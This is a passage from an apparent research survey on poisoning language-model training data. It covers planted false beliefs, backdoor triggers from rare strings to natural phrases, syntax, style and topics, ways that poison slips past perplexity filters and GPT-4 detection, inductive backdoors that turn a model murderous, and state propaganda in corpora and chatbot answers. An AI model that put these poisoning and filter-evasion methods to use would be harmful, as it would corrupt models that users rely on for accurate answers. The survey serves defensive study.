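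Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how robust such beliefs are. For each of 24 falsehoods, a language model wrote research papers, news articles, textbook passages and other documents as if the falsehood were true. The team mixed 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the mixture. They sorted the falsehoods by plausibility.

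| Kind of falsehood | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held; the model's internal signals resembled those for true facts |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Held; internal signals resembled true facts in three of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held, but internal signals differed from true facts |
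| Gross error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Took hold in part and often gave way under scrutiny |

One set of experiments tested whether a model used the falsehood without being asked about it. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write software for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. In another set, the researchers put pressure on the model by telling it that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false, asking it to find the error in a text, or having a second model argue against it over four turns. The plausible falsehoods mostly survived these tests. More reasoning hardly helped. One reasoning model recalled that 350°F is the common advice and still settled on 450°F.

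The gross errors behaved differently. For example, a model taught the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Models generally learned a falsehood better when the original model had given the false answer a higher probability, and that probability alone explained about 60% of the variation on most tests. The unmodified model already leaned towards the false versions of recent events, because the team had picked real events that were surprising, so training accounts for only part of the success with those events.

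The researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and found no difference in how well the model learned the falsehood. Realism also mattered much less than whether the documents stated the falsehood clearly and agreed with one another. A quality filter may therefore remove badly written poisoned documents that would have worked, but good writing isn't what makes the documents that pass it effective.

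These results are weak evidence of how many such documents would be needed in a pretraining corpus. Half of the fine-tuning documents supported one falsehood, compared with one token in 100,000 in the vaccine experiment. The false documents also came at the end of training, with no true documents chosen to contradict them. Even so, it typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents before the model adopted a falsehood, well above the 250 that can be enough for a backdoor.

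### Repeating a falsehood and acting on it

Slocum and colleagues write about belief, but they measured behaviour and internal signals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that we can't assume a model believes an inserted fact, since it may be playing a role or responding to the context. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a partial replication of the Anthropic work, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp, checkable beliefs.

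*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about one false fact with a model trained to accept whatever facts its prompt lists. The document-trained models held to the false fact better when someone argued against it. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, training a 3-billion-parameter model on a falsehood changed related beliefs to match, but it also changed unrelated ones. In an 8-billion-parameter model, fewer unrelated beliefs changed, but the related ones did not always change to match.

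Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a wide gap between a model's statements and its behavior. They continued training eight models on text with 1,000 false statements for each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and gave control models the same text with the true capitals. In direct comparisons, the poisoned models assigned the false capital a higher probability than the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

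The models then played a game without being told it was one. Eight cards each named a city. For each of seven different groups of four cards, the model had to say whether the group included the country's capital. A fixed rule then picked the card that best fitted the answers.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | False card picked, control | False card picked, poisoned | Correct card, control | Correct card, poisoned |
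|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |

Part of the gap comes from the rules. The true and false cards differ on four of the seven questions, and the false card normally wins only if at least three of those four answers point to it. But the smallest model favoured the false side on only 42% of these questions individually, compared with 27–29% for the controls, so the falsehood's effect was already much weaker before the rule was applied. The falsehood also led to other wrong answers. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26 points, while its choice of the false capital rose by only 10, because a mixture of true and false answers can point to a third city.

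Differences in the training texts explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and the finding of Slocum and colleagues that falsehoods affect a model's work on software and cost estimates. "The capital of France is Berlin" is a gross error, stated in templates, whereas the documents Slocum and colleagues used described a world in which the falsehood made sense. In their tests, using more varied documents hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on indirect ones. A single sentence repeated on many pages may therefore teach a model to do little more than recite it.

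Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit deliberately. Models trained on 100 passages of such posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text, asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires. Models trained on corrected versions did so in 3, and models trained on neutral text in 1. Posts that gave the correct count of 24 but kept the misleading language about arrests still led models to repeat the false story. A fact-checker who looked only at the number would have passed those posts.

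The same study helps explain why general benchmarks are a poor guide to whether a model has been poisoned. A model trained on false capitals lost 4.4 points on MMLU, but the control trained on true capitals lost almost as much. The falsehoods accounted for only 0.3 points of the drop, a difference that chance could explain.

### True documents on the same point

In a real corpus, a false document rarely stands alone. Many thousands of pages say that Paris is the capital of France or that plants release oxygen, and a planted document has to compete with them. In the simplest model of this competition, a language model reproduces the frequencies in its training text. If *T* documents state the truth on some point and *F* documents state one falsehood, the model gives the falsehood with probability

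*F* / (*T* + *F*).

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested how the proportion of false texts affects a model's answers. They continued pretraining four already trained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 facts. Each text gave either the correct answer or a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille for the capital of France. When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the wrong answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% the rate was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%, reaching about 64% in the largest model. They write in the abstract that poisoning of "50–100%" flips over 55% of responses, but this is true only of the upper end of that range.

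The models gave false answers less often than false texts appeared in the corpus, so the truth kept some advantage. Part of that advantage must come from the original pretraining, in which the models had already learned most of these facts. The experiment therefore tests updating a model, not training one from scratch. Its corpus also contained only the disputed facts, unlike any real training corpus.

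*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) offers another reason why models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one. Training rewards a model for predicting text accurately, and random mistakes in a calculation are harder to learn than the correct answer because they don't follow from the question. The correct answer's advantage shrank when the false answers followed a pattern that the model could learn. The total probability of false answers then rose above their share in the training data, although the correct answer remained more likely than the particular false one. Errors that form a coherent false account of a subject would therefore be more dangerous than the same number of unrelated errors. By this reasoning, Poison Fountain's scattered mistakes look weak.

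The paper also describes how comparing the truth with one falsehood at a time can understate the effect. Suppose half of the texts on some point are false, but in *N* equally common ways. A model that copies these frequencies gives the truth a probability of 0.5 and each falsehood 0.5/*N*, so it rates the truth above any single falsehood even though it is wrong half of the time. A fair measure has to add up the probabilities of all the false answers. The human reviewers of the medical models did something close to this by counting any harmful statement rather than looking for one chosen claim.

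### Why rare topics are more exposed

The frequency model makes the case for rare topics easy to see. The numbers of true documents below are invented.

| True documents on the point | False documents for a 10% share | False documents for a 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 11,100 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | about 110 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 6 | 50 |

The influence of false articles depends on how many documents in the corpus address the exact point, not the general subject. A few hundred would be a tiny share of the texts on depression, but they might outnumber everything about a new or little-used drug. Similarly, many pages mention vaccines only in passing, and 2,000 articles devoted to their supposed dangers have more influence than 2,000 such mentions. This may explain how false text could have a measurable effect when it makes up only one token in 100,000.

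Filters can change this balance. If true documents survive at the rate *p*<sub>T</sub> and false ones at the rate *p*<sub>F</sub>, the false share after filtering is

*p*<sub>F</sub>*F* / (*p*<sub>T</sub>*T* + *p*<sub>F</sub>*F*).

A filter that can't tell true documents from false ones leaves the false share unchanged, however much text it discards. A filter that favours a certain format can raise that share. In the comparison of formats described earlier, FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept about 63% of encyclopedia-style text and 11% of news. If 900 true news reports and 100 false encyclopedia-style articles covered the same event, filtering at those rates would raise the false share from 10% to about 39%. The filter would not have this effect if the true sources were also encyclopedia-style.

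The direct evidence on rare topics is mixed. Churina and colleagues found that concrete, well-known facts shifted more than specialised ones, the opposite of what one might expect. Rare topics could still be easier to poison because fewer true texts cover them, since the experiment gave every fact the same ratio of true to false texts, while a real corpus would contain far more true texts about well-known facts. But the result suggests that a model's familiarity with a fact offers less protection than one might hope once new training text contradicts it. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found that falsehoods took hold less well when the model had previously treated them as improbable.

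In a related experiment, *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could recognise misinformation in their prompts, rather than in their training data. GPT-4o recognised 91% of passages with a simple factual error when it knew the relevant fact and 88% when it didn't. Qwen2.5-72B recognised 57% and 44%. Models thus find false text harder to recognise when they don't know the subject, though they can still notice inconsistencies within a passage.

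More pretraining may not teach a model to tell true claims from plausible false ones. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models at successive stages of training on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. The models went back and forth between following what is true and what merely sounds true.

No one has yet pretrained models from scratch with the same number of false documents about a common subject and a rare one while separately varying the number of true documents. For now, the claim that rare topics are more vulnerable to false documents rests on measurements made under other conditions and on arithmetic that is hard to dispute, since the same number of false documents makes up a larger share of the text about a rare topic.

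## Ordinary phrases as backdoor triggers

A planted falsehood about a common drug competes with all the true statements about that drug in a model's training data. A backdoor can avoid most of that competition because it affects the model only when an input contains the trigger, and the attacker can choose a trigger that rarely appears in other text. Early researchers therefore used meaningless strings, but these are easy to spot, so later researchers tried names, common phrases, sentence patterns, writing styles and whole topics.

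### Why early triggers were rare strings

According to *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022), the first backdoor attack on text used a fixed sentence as its trigger. With that sentence in 3% of the training examples, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) used two-letter strings such as "cf" as triggers. Adding "cf" to a scathing film review made a review classifier label it positive with nearly 100% confidence.

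Kurita and colleagues chose rare strings such as "cf" as triggers for two reasons. A common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor in unrelated texts, and someone would notice. Later fine-tuning would also overwrite a backdoor tied to a common word, because ordinary examples are full of common words but almost never contain "cf". The researchers tampered with a model's weights rather than its training text, but both reasons apply to poisoned text too.

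The drawback is that a language model finds a meaningless string very surprising. Take a ten-word sentence with a perplexity of 50, and insert a string to which the model gives a probability of one in a million. If the other words' probabilities stay the same, the average in the perplexity formula rises from 3.91 to

(10 × 3.91 + 13.8) / 11 = 4.81,

and perplexity rises from 50 to about 123. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, based a defence on this effect. As *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes it, the method computes a text's perplexity, deletes each word in turn and computes it again. A large change suggests that the text is poisoned.

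The same string on an 800-word page would raise perplexity only from 50 to 50.6, so it would have little effect on a filter that scores whole pages. A word-by-word check could still find it, but would need 800 more calculations for that page. Such checks are also unreliable on short texts. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) tested a simplified version that deletes every word whose removal lowers perplexity. The backdoors still worked 80% of the time on one dataset and 88% on another, down 20 and 12 percentage points.

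### Names and familiar phrases

If the trigger is "cf", the attacker has to get that string into an input to activate the backdoor. Users write "James Bond" or "Apple iPhone" on their own, so a backdoor triggered by such a name can affect them without the attacker altering their input.

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, tested ordinary phrases as triggers on a program that labels film reviews, trained on 67,439 examples. They added 50 negative sentences about a James Bond film, each falsely labelled "positive". The program then labelled every negative test sentence about the film as positive, while its accuracy on other reviews fell by at most 0.1 points. The same method worked for the insult "this talentless actor".

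A developer who noticed the problem could search the training data for "James Bond" and find all 50 examples. The team therefore made a second set without the phrase, replacing its words with others that would have a similar effect in training. Fifty of these examples made the attack succeed 49% of the time, but the substitutions often produced broken English, such as "J flows brilliant is great".

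Perplexity was a poor way to find the poisoned examples. When the researchers ranked the training examples from highest to lowest perplexity, the top 622, or about 9%, included only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones. A random sample of that size would have included about four or five. Many honest reviews also had high perplexity because their writers used a dense or playful style.

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues moved from single-purpose programs to language models that follow instructions. They fine-tuned models on about 5,000 examples from ten datasets and added 100 examples in which negative text about James Bond had a positive label. The resulting model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts about Bond, averaged over 13 tasks that were not in its training data. Some of those tasks involved detecting insults or threats.

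Wan and colleagues also tried to filter out the poison by partly training a model on the data and removing the examples whose answers had the lowest probability under that model. Discarding 6.3% of the data removed half of the poison, and after retraining, the attack succeeded 35.2% of the time. This filter responds to a mismatch between a text and its label, so it is closer to checking truth than page perplexity is. But its efficiency depended on how long the model had been trained. To remove half of the poison, they had to discard 22.4% of the data when the model had not been fine-tuned on it, and 53.2% when the model had been trained for too long.

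### Sentence structure, style and topic

A name is still a fixed string that someone can search for. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) used sentence structure as the trigger instead. A program paraphrased ordinary sentences into an uncommon grammatical pattern that opens with a subordinate clause. Each paraphrase kept roughly the original meaning and contained no suspicious word.

Another attack rewrote text in the style of the Bible or of poetry. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports that it succeeded more than 90% of the time and strongly resisted ONION. ONION checks for outliers word by word, but the style is spread across the whole sentence, so deleting one word doesn't remove it.

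These triggers have drawbacks for the attacker. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) describes triggers based on syntax or style as harder to notice but less effective than individual words. A page of modern product advice in biblical English would also puzzle a human reader, though a perplexity filter might not flag it. Some grammatical patterns are also uncommon, so a classifier could still learn to recognise them.

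Topics are the least conspicuous triggers. A model with a topical backdoor might answer most questions normally but slant its answers when a particular company or politician comes up. The attacker doesn't need fixed wording, or anything unusual in the training text or the user's question. Such a backdoor is hard to distinguish from belief manipulation. The models that Graf and colleagues trained to favour Citroën also behaved unusually on only one subject.

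Research on such attacks is limited. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found only four papers on poisoning instruction-following models with concepts as triggers. Defences are often tested on older triggers. For example, *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests its method on rare words, a fixed phrase and the sentence pattern from *Hidden Killer*.

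### The trigger, the surrounding text and the behaviour taught

The trigger, the text around it, or the behaviour it teaches can reveal that a document is poisoned. All three have to read well for the document to pass as ordinary writing.

In a second attack, Wan and colleagues tried to make a model fail at every task whenever the input mentioned a chosen name. The trigger was a household name and the questions were ordinary, but the poisoned examples were not well written, because each answer was either a random word or the trigger itself, whatever the question. The trained model's answers to inputs with the trigger averaged two characters, compared with 27 for a clean model.

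The French team that built the Gaperon models planted harmless backdoors during pretraining so that other researchers could study them. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words in otherwise natural English text, which then continues in French or German. The words are real Latin, but in English web text they are much closer to an odd string than to an ordinary phrase.

The team used 25,600 poisoned samples per trigger, and each sample appeared once in training.

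| Gaperon model | Switches to French | Switches to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The team trained these models on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a backdoor at a realistic scale from text it trains on only once. It doesn't show how few samples would have been enough, since the team used about a hundred times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed. The experiment also didn't test filtering, because the team inserted the samples directly into the training data. A filter might detect the change of language most easily, since a page that is half French could fail a test for English, while three Latin words hardly affect the score of a long page.

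In *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, the trigger, the surrounding text and the answers are all fluent. A language model chose an everyday phrase, wrote instructions that contained it, and supplied the answers the attacker wanted. It then judged its own examples, revised unnatural ones up to three times, and discarded any that still read badly. The researchers mixed the remaining examples with 1,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned several models on the result.

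In one test, the phrase "fast food" was supposed to make a model recommend McDonald's. Llama 3.1 8B did so 61% of the time after training on only 10 poisoned examples, and 96% of the time after training on 200. These results lack a baseline from an unpoisoned model, which presumably also mentions McDonald's quite often when asked about fast food. In a second test, the trigger was supposed to make the model assert that McDonald's is a famous AI company. This test is easier to interpret because a normal model would almost never say that.

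| Poisoned examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 61% | 13% |
| 50 | 90% | 100% | 23% |
| 100 | 95% | 100% | 44% |
| 200 | 98% | 100% | 63% |

The natural trigger was sometimes less effective than a crude one. With 200 examples, an artificial string at the start of the prompt worked 90% of the time on Qwen, compared with 63% for the natural phrase. Natural phrases did worse still in long documents. When the team tried to make a model recommend accepting any scientific paper whose abstract contained a certain phrase, the attack succeeded 56% of the time, even though half of the training data was poisoned. They suspect that the length of the papers diluted the trigger.

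The team then asked GPT-4 to pick out poisoned prompts. It recognised nearly all of those with crude triggers but only 5–8% of AutoBackdoor's. This is partly because a language model had already revised or removed the prompts that seemed unnatural, though we can't tell how much that contributed without a detection rate for the first drafts. GPT-4 also saw only the prompts. A fact-checker who read the answers would easily have caught the claim about McDonald's.

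If the training text contains no answers, a filter can't find poison by checking them. *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which a "student" model writes answers and a "teacher" model supplies the probabilities it would have given to each possible next word. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The team first gave the teacher a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. The triggers were real but infrequent words that fitted naturally into a prompt, such as a formal verb in place of a common one.

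The student's training set contained these prompts but no harmful answers. When 0.5% of the prompts included the trigger, the backdoor worked in the student 32% to 72% of the time, depending on the pair of models. At 2%, the highest rate was 89%. Removing every harmful answer the student wrote during training did not stop the backdoor from spreading.

To a filter that checks only the student's training text, the attack would appear as some natural prompts with a slightly unusual word. But the attacker also has to control the teacher, and someone who only plants web pages doesn't. The backdoor was also imprecise. In the setting with the 89% success rate, the student gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts without the trigger, though that figure varied a lot between runs.

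| Poison | Trigger | Surrounding text | Behaviour in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, name included | Ordinary name | Ordinary | False label |
| Wallace and colleagues, name hidden | Absent | Often garbled | False label |
| Wan and colleagues, every task | Ordinary name | Ordinary | Irrelevant word |
| *Gaperon* | Three Latin words | Ordinary | Fluent French or German |
| Li and colleagues | Ordinary phrase | Ordinary | Fluent but biased or false answer |
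| Fu and colleagues, student's data | Infrequent word | Ordinary | Absent |

### Harmless statements that add up

Most of the behaviours in the table involve a false label or a bad answer, so a good enough fact-checker could catch many of them. Wan and colleagues also tested poisoned examples in which every label was correct. They selected positive texts about James Bond, favouring ones that repeated the name and that a model tended to mistake for negative. They removed any mislabelled texts by hand.

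With 100 of these examples, the attack succeeded 55.6% of the time, about three-fifths of the rate with false labels. The rate rose to 71.6% with 200 examples and 77.6% with 400. Only positive texts about Bond were selected, so the model learned that texts about Bond are always positive. Checking the labels one by one would not reveal this, because they are all correct.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 90 personal details that fit Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each detail was harmless, and none identified Hitler by itself. The model still took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects.

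Harmless details can identify someone when combined. If each detail applied to half of all people, independently of the others, one person in four would match the first two, and only one in 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, would match 33. Real details aren't independent, but 90 of them could overlap a great deal and still identify one person.

The same study introduced inductive backdoors, in which a model infers both the trigger and the behaviour instead of memorising them from examples. The team trained a model on the benevolent goals of the title character in the second Terminator film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, it adopted the Terminator's murderous goals from that film. It had combined the training examples with information about the films from its earlier training.

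Even a perfect fact-checker would let such data through. A statement that someone likes Wagner can be true, and wanting to protect people is a good goal. The harm comes from the combination of documents and from the model's existing knowledge. Quality classifiers and fact-checkers normally assess one document at a time. Duplicate removal compares documents, but only for matching wording, and a document about someone's taste in music shares no wording with one about their place of birth.

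A checker could look for suspicious patterns across a whole collection, but unpoisoned collections have patterns too. A good film may receive 100 favourable reviews, and a biography consists of details that fit one person. It is also unclear whether this kind of poison would work in pretraining. In a small fine-tuning set, the model can attribute all 90 answers to one speaker. On the web, the same details would be scattered among pages by and about millions of people, and the model would have no cue to combine them.

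### From fine-tuning to filtered web text

Nearly all of these results come from fine-tuning, where poison makes up a much larger share of the data than it could in pretraining. Wan and colleagues' 100 poisoned examples were about 2% of their training set. AutoBackdoor's two McDonald's tests used one poisoned example for every 5 to 100 clean ones, and in its test on scientific papers, 10% to 50% of the data was poisoned. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* poisons 10% of the examples outside the target category in its defence tests. Of the attacks described here, only Gaperon's took place during pretraining, and its triggers were odd strings.

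Hardly anyone has used a pretraining filter to score poisoned text with natural triggers. Zhang and colleagues ran three published poison sets through such filters, but the triggers in the two prose sets were a rare word and "SUDO". The result for AutoBackdoor's examples is hard to predict. They consist of instructions with fluent answers, the kind of text the DCLM classifier learned to prefer. But the Gopher rules remove very short documents, so a brief exchange might never reach the classifier.

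A natural trigger also faces a difficulty in pretraining that fine-tuning experiments largely avoid. If an attacker plants 250 documents with a string that appears nowhere else, every document with that string teaches the backdoor. If the trigger is a phrase that also appears in a million honest documents, the poisoned share is only

250 / 1,000,250 = 0.025%.

The figure of one million is invented, but it is probably too low for a phrase like "fast food". AutoBackdoor's 1,000 clean instructions presumably contained few mentions of fast food, so the phrase was almost as rare in that set as "cf" is on the web. The 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor with a rare trigger may therefore be far too few for a common one.

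An attacker could use an unusual combination of ordinary words as a trigger, or a topic that few people write about. Such a combination can read naturally and still be rare in honest text, so few clean examples would counteract the poisoned ones. The distillation study used infrequent words for a similar purpose, but it put the backdoor into the teacher by fine-tuning. Gaperon's Latin words don't settle whether ordinary words would work, since English pages seldom use the Latin ones for anything else.

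## State propaganda in filtered training corpora

True statements can teach a model something harmful, as the correctly labelled texts about James Bond did. Government propaganda often works similarly. A report on a party congress may give the dates, speakers and votes correctly but leave out every critic, and a fact-checker might find nothing to correct. Professional journalists write and edit such text, so it has few of the faults that quality filters look for.

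Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers through training, when developers collect the text and a model learns from it, or through search, when the chatbot fetches web pages to answer a question. Training filters affect only the first route. A developer can block a chatbot from fetching a site, but text learned in training is much harder to remove.

### Chinese state media in CulturaX

The best evidence on the training route comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A 2025 version was titled *Propaganda is already influencing large language models*. The team searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages.

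Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) filtered the *CulturaX* corpus by first removing sites on a blacklist that schools use to block pornography, hacking and other content. They then measured each page in a dozen ways, including length, repetition and perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia, and dropped pages that fell in roughly the worst tenth on any measure. Finally, they removed duplicates. None of these steps checks whether a page is true or why someone published it.

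For comparison, Waight and colleagues assembled two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One has 423,134 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The other has 198,693 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. To find copied text, the team compared runs of five words. If no run occurs twice in a document, the similarity of two documents with *a* and *b* runs is

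(number of runs in common) / √(*ab*),

and the team counted a match at 0.2 or more. An article with 250 runs and a web page with 1,000 would need to share 100. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3 and attributed 86% and 95% of them to copying, either from each other or from a common source.

About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24.0%. When the researchers searched for Chinese Wikipedia's text in the same way, they found that matches to official text were about 12 times as common. They also report a ratio of 41, but that comparison is uneven because it counts official text wherever it appears and Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site.

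These figures describe only the filtered corpus. Without running the same search on the unfiltered crawl, we can't tell whether the filters removed most of the official text or kept it at a higher rate than other text.

Most of the matching pages contained stretches of official wording among other material, rather than being reprints. Only 12.2% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, compared with 7.6% of all Chinese documents. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. The researchers think standard official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet, and this explains more of the matches than direct copying from state outlets. The people who wrote some of these pages may therefore not have been trying to persuade anyone.

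### How the text changed a model's answers

To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained a separate version on each of three sets of documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and other Chinese pages from CulturaX. They then fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a model without the extra pretraining.

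After only 6,400 scripted articles, the answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less often. The answers to one question show how far the models could move:

| Extra training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power |
| 64,000 other CulturaX pages | Yes, under the Communist Party |
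| 64,000 unscripted state-controlled articles | No, it has a hybrid system |
| 64,000 scripted articles | No, it is a democracy |

Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed most of the effect of planted comments, whereas the effect of propaganda in Waight and colleagues' experiment survived it. But the experiment favoured the propaganda by adding it late in training, when text has more influence, and by including little other Chinese text to dilute it. Waight and colleagues therefore present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, not as a reproduction of commercial training.

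Messing and other researchers could not inspect the training data of commercial models, so they gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese pages. This suggests that the models had seen official wording in training, though some of it may have come from foreign newspapers that quoted it. Messing repeated the test on newer models and found substantially higher rates.

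The team also asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that judges couldn't tell the original language. Nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other subjects. With language models as judges, the figure ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus.

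A difference between languages is weaker evidence about state media than the training experiment, because ordinary Chinese writers may also write more favourably about China than English-language writers do. The team therefore compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Models tended to favour a government more in its own language where the press was less free. Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this favourability in current models. Countries without a free press also differ in other ways, but patriotism alone wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

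A more favourable answer is not necessarily propaganda. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 2.4% of DeepSeek-R1's answers in Traditional Chinese counted as propaganda, compared with 1.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. In English, both rates were below 0.2%.

The country a model was adapted for does not predict its leanings. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested four models built from the same base model on ten disputed claims about the war in Ukraine. When the questions were in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian claims least, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected them most firmly.

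### The Pravda network and the search route

Pravda is a network of pro-Kremlin websites that present themselves as news sites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it had about 150 sites, which republished content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of publishing original stories.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, report that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Militarnyi's *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* reports that they gave no answer 18% of the time, so they refuted the claims about 48% of the time.

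Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, using four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, and got 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used them to support the claim.

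All 34 citations came in answers to the ten questions about narrow or obscure claims, rather than the three about widely debunked ones. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, subjects on which search finds few good sources. Rare topics pose a similar problem in training, where a few false documents can outnumber the true ones.

The two error rates are hard to compare. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions, used obscure ones designed to get past safety measures, and counted as errors some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own 416 answers contain little more information than a much smaller sample would, because three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same verdicts each time they got the same question. Neither study estimates how often ordinary users see these claims.

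Data voids and manipulation can occur together. A network can deliberately fill a void, or create one by inventing a story that no reputable outlet has covered. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial, and a NewsGuard editor's article in Lawfare describes both data voids and deliberate flooding.

Both studies mainly concern what chatbots find through search. A link to a Pravda page suggests that the chatbot found the page by searching, while a false claim without a link could have come from search or training. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if Russia had successfully "groomed" the models, such citations would appear across all kinds of questions. Looking for citations tests what search returns, because a model that had learned a claim in training could repeat it without citing anything.

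Newer audits have the same limit. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) report in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* that the Pravda network had grown to nearly 300 active sites and published 6.3 million articles in 2025, up from 3.6 million the year before. Anthropic's Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 3 of 20 answers to questions worded as typical users might ask them. In one, it falsely said that 450 Ukrainians die each month crossing the river Tisza to avoid the draft, and it linked to a Pravda site. The NewsGuard team calls this a sharp increase because Claude cited Russian state-affiliated sources only 4% of the time in earlier audits. But with only 20 questions, the true rate could be between about 3% and 38%.

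Blocking the sites may not be enough even for search. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

### Pravda text and the training route

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. This shows that the text reached a common source of training data, but not that it passed any developer's filters.

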